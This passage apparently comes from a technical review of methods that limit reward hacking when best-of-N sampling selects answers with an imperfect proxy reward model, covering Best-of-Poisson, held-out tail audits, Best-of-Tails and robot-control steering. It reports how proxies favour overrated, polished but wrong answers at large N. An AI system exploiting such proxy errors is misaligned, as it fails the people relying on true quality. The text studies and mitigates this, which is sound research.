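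Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the labels could come from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The operator needs these labels only once, for calibration. But HedgeTune will find the strength that is best by the judge's standard, so it won't correct for any errors the judge shares with the proxy.

In their more realistic experiment, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. A larger reward model supplied the preferences and served as the true reward, and in some runs 25% of the labels were noisy. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen N or β reached the peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the base policy did best. They found these settings by ordinary search, which also needs some measure of true reward.

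### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-N density over the random number of samples gives

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

The largest density ratio is μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples.

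When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Best-of-Poisson density is very close to that of the exponentially reweighted policy, which has the highest expected proxy reward for its KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues find that, at equal expected proxy reward, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. For example, best-of-2 reaches an average rank of 0.667 at a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. Best-of-Poisson and the reweighted policy both reach that rank at 0.173 nats, although Best-of-Poisson draws 2.4 samples on average instead of 2.

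This advantage soon disappears. With evenly spread scores, best-of-64 is within about 0.0001 nats of the reweighted policy. Using the proxy reward efficiently also doesn't protect against the proxy's errors. With the proxy that fails in the top 1%, Best-of-Poisson reaches at most 0.807, with about 10.5 samples on average, while best-of-N reaches 0.814.

### Testing a cap on held-out prompts

A strength that looks best on one set of labelled prompts may owe some of its lead to chance. Gui and colleagues therefore choose it on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. They call the procedure a tail audit:

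1. On one half, compare the accuracy of the four top-scored answers to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32. The difference is the tail excess.
2. If the tail excess is negative, cap N at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gives the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, keep N at 32.
3. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

They applied it to the 65 pairings of task and reward model mentioned earlier, which they call cells. These combine 13 reward models with five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with about 500 prompts each. Only six cells had a negative tail excess, all of them in programming:

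| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Gain from the cap on held-out prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

After correction for the number of tests, the gains for Skywork-Llama and the smaller InternLM2 model are no longer significant. In four of the six cells the best N is 1, so under the audit, that reward model should not be used for code. Even a large model can fail this way, as Nemotron does with 340 billion parameters.

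The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 cells, and essentially all of that gain came from these six. Soft best-of-32 on ranks, with β also chosen on half of the prompts, did almost as well, with an average gain of 9.2 points in the six cells, the same as the cap's to one decimal place.

A plain test of ranking accuracy would have found the same problem, because the six reward models ranked pairs of programs little better than chance, or worse. The cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 halves, eight in programming and one in graduate-level science questions. Given one half where the cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess correctly identifies which is which 98.3% of the time and ranking accuracy does so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit also shows which values of N are at risk.

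Gui and colleagues also looked at the wrong programs that the six reward models ranked highest. These programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python with a description of the function. They looked more polished, but the comparison doesn't show that polish caused the high scores.

### Caps that do not carry over

An audit result applies to one pairing of base policy and reward model. For Eurus, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Going from the best N to 32 lost 1.1 points with Llama-3-8B and 17.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. The other five cells also changed sign between base policies. A cap chosen on a mixture of base policies can therefore be wrong for each of them.

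The format of the reward model's input matters too. Gui and colleagues took 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored them with the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model in four ways:

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss from the best N to N = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 |
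| Placeholder instead of the question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6-point loss is statistically clear. Hiding the question does not seem to explain it on its own, because the placeholder also hides the question and did little harm. The answer-only input also presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply by the assistant, and that change of role may be responsible. An operator therefore has to audit the exact input format that the deployed system uses.

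### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues set the strength separately for each prompt, using only the proxy rewards of its sampled answers. Their method, Best-of-Tails, first estimates how closely the scores crowd towards the maximum. With scores between 0 and 1, it takes the K highest, where K is about √N, and averages

log[ (1 − next highest score) / (1 − score) ],

where the next highest score is the one in place K + 1. This is the Hill estimate κ̂.

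Suppose K is 3 and the fourth-highest score is 0.92. Then κ̂ is 1.39 if the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, but only 0.16 if they are 0.94, 0.93 and 0.925. Hsu and colleagues would call the first tail heavier, a use of the word that is unrelated to heavy-tailed errors.

The estimate determines the type of penalty through

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts. The penalty is the Tsallis divergence of order α,

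(E_ref[w^α] − 1) / (α − 1),

where w is the density ratio. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. For a rule that returns a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time and otherwise samples normally, the penalty is 0.08 near α = 1, 2.0 at α = 1.5 and 100 at α = 2. Best-of-Tails thus penalizes large density ratios more heavily when many scores are close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues justify this with an approximate regret bound, in which high scores that are rare reward harder selection.

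This approach is limited because scores alone don't show which answers are good. If two prompts have identical scores, Best-of-Tails treats them the same way, even if the top-scoring 1% of answers are right for one prompt and wrong for the other.

### Linear weights and the exact chi-squared rule

Best-of-Tails gives each sampled answer the weight

[1 + (α−1)·r̂/β]^(1/(α−1))

and divides by the sum of the weights. This is exact for the KL penalty, because adding a constant to every score multiplies all the exponential weights by the same factor. For other values of α, the exact solution first shifts all the scores by a common amount so that the weights average 1. Hsu and colleagues mention such a shift in their derivation, but the algorithm leaves it out.

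The omission makes a large difference at α = 2, where the weight is 1 + r̂/β. For the four equally likely answers used earlier to illustrate the chi-squared rule, the probabilities are:

| Score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Tails, α = 2, β = 0.1 | 4.5% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 2, β close to 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Exact chi-squared rule, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

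The exact rule returns only the top answer once β is small enough, but the linear weights never become more selective than weights proportional to the scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density of the selected answer's score approaches 2u as β shrinks, which is the density for best-of-2. At α = 1.5, the limit is best-of-3. Drawing more samples doesn't raise either limit.

The exact chi-squared rule can favor overrated answers as strongly as best-of-N does. Hsu and colleagues argue that the rule stays conservative however small β becomes, but this is true of the linear weights, not the exact rule.

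The Best-of-Tails paper tested its method with N up to 1,024 on three sets of questions with checkable answers, using three base policies and four reward models. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N. Inference-time pessimism stopped improving early, as it would if it were run with the linear weights. Best-of-Tails was more accurate than the other rules in some combinations of policy, reward model and question set, such as Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. In others it roughly matched best-of-N or pessimism. Its stability at large N may come as much from selecting mildly on all questions as from estimating the tail.

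The method needs no labels while it runs, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that settings such as κ₀ and K need validation. The operator also has to choose β. Checking whether any of these choices improves true reward requires labels.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses how unfamiliar an answer looks, another signal that needs no labels. The version that worked best trains a small network on ordinary answers to predict an internal layer of the reward model, then subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each score. Predicting a random network's output instead gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's layer.

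The next table gives the results with Llama-3.2-3B as the base policy and the small OASST reward model. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward score only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

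The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. Combining the reward score with the penalty helped on GSM8K, but on the other two sets the combination still lost accuracy at large N, and ignoring the reward score would have been better. The right weight on the penalty therefore depends on the task, and *From Curiosity to Caution* offers no way to find it without labels. Part of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, since the paper's main example of a penalized answer lacked the required format.

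### Soft selection in robot control

The same problem arises when a robot chooses among possible movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to predicted object positions or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

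Across 60 simulated task cases, best-of-75 with the flawed simulators raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. Selection helped on average but made results much worse on some tasks that the researchers picked out. When the robot had to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75.

Khattar and colleagues then tried soft best-of-75 with four values of β. The best value for each error gave these results:

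| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft best-of-75 | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are modest. With 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is about 3 points if the episodes are independent. Choosing the best β after seeing the results also biases the comparison in favour of soft selection. The best β was one sixteenth of the typical spread of the scores for the weak arm, one eighth for the strong arm and half for position noise, so an operator would need to know the type of error to choose β well.

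They also tried to learn from data how much weight to give safety and progress. For the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. The new weights raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% with the strong arm, but reduced it and increased violations with the weak arm.

Filtering out actions that look unsafe doesn't solve the problem either. With position noise, Khattar and colleagues allowed only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, but the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The flawed predictions marked these actions as safe, so a filter that uses only those predictions can't remove them.

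### How many labels an audit takes

Gui and colleagues' programming data contain 507 prompts with 32 answers each, or about 16,000 labels. A computer can produce that many labels cheaply by running tests, but having experts read the answers would be expensive. Even with this much data, the 95% interval for the loss with Eurus runs from 1.8 to 10.0 points, so smaller losses could easily go unnoticed.

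An operator can save labels by labelling mainly the answers with the highest scores. Best-of-100 picks from the top 3% of answers about 95% of the time. In a pool of 1,000 answers, labelling the top 30 is therefore enough to estimate the accuracy of best-of-100 to within about 5 points. Checking whether a smaller N would be better requires labelling lower-scoring answers too.

The lemma on invisible tails implies that even a carefully chosen cap cannot make up for a pool that is too small. With 507 prompts, the standard error of the accuracy is up to 2 points. A flaw in the top thousandth of answers lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points at N = 32, so an audit at that N could easily miss it.
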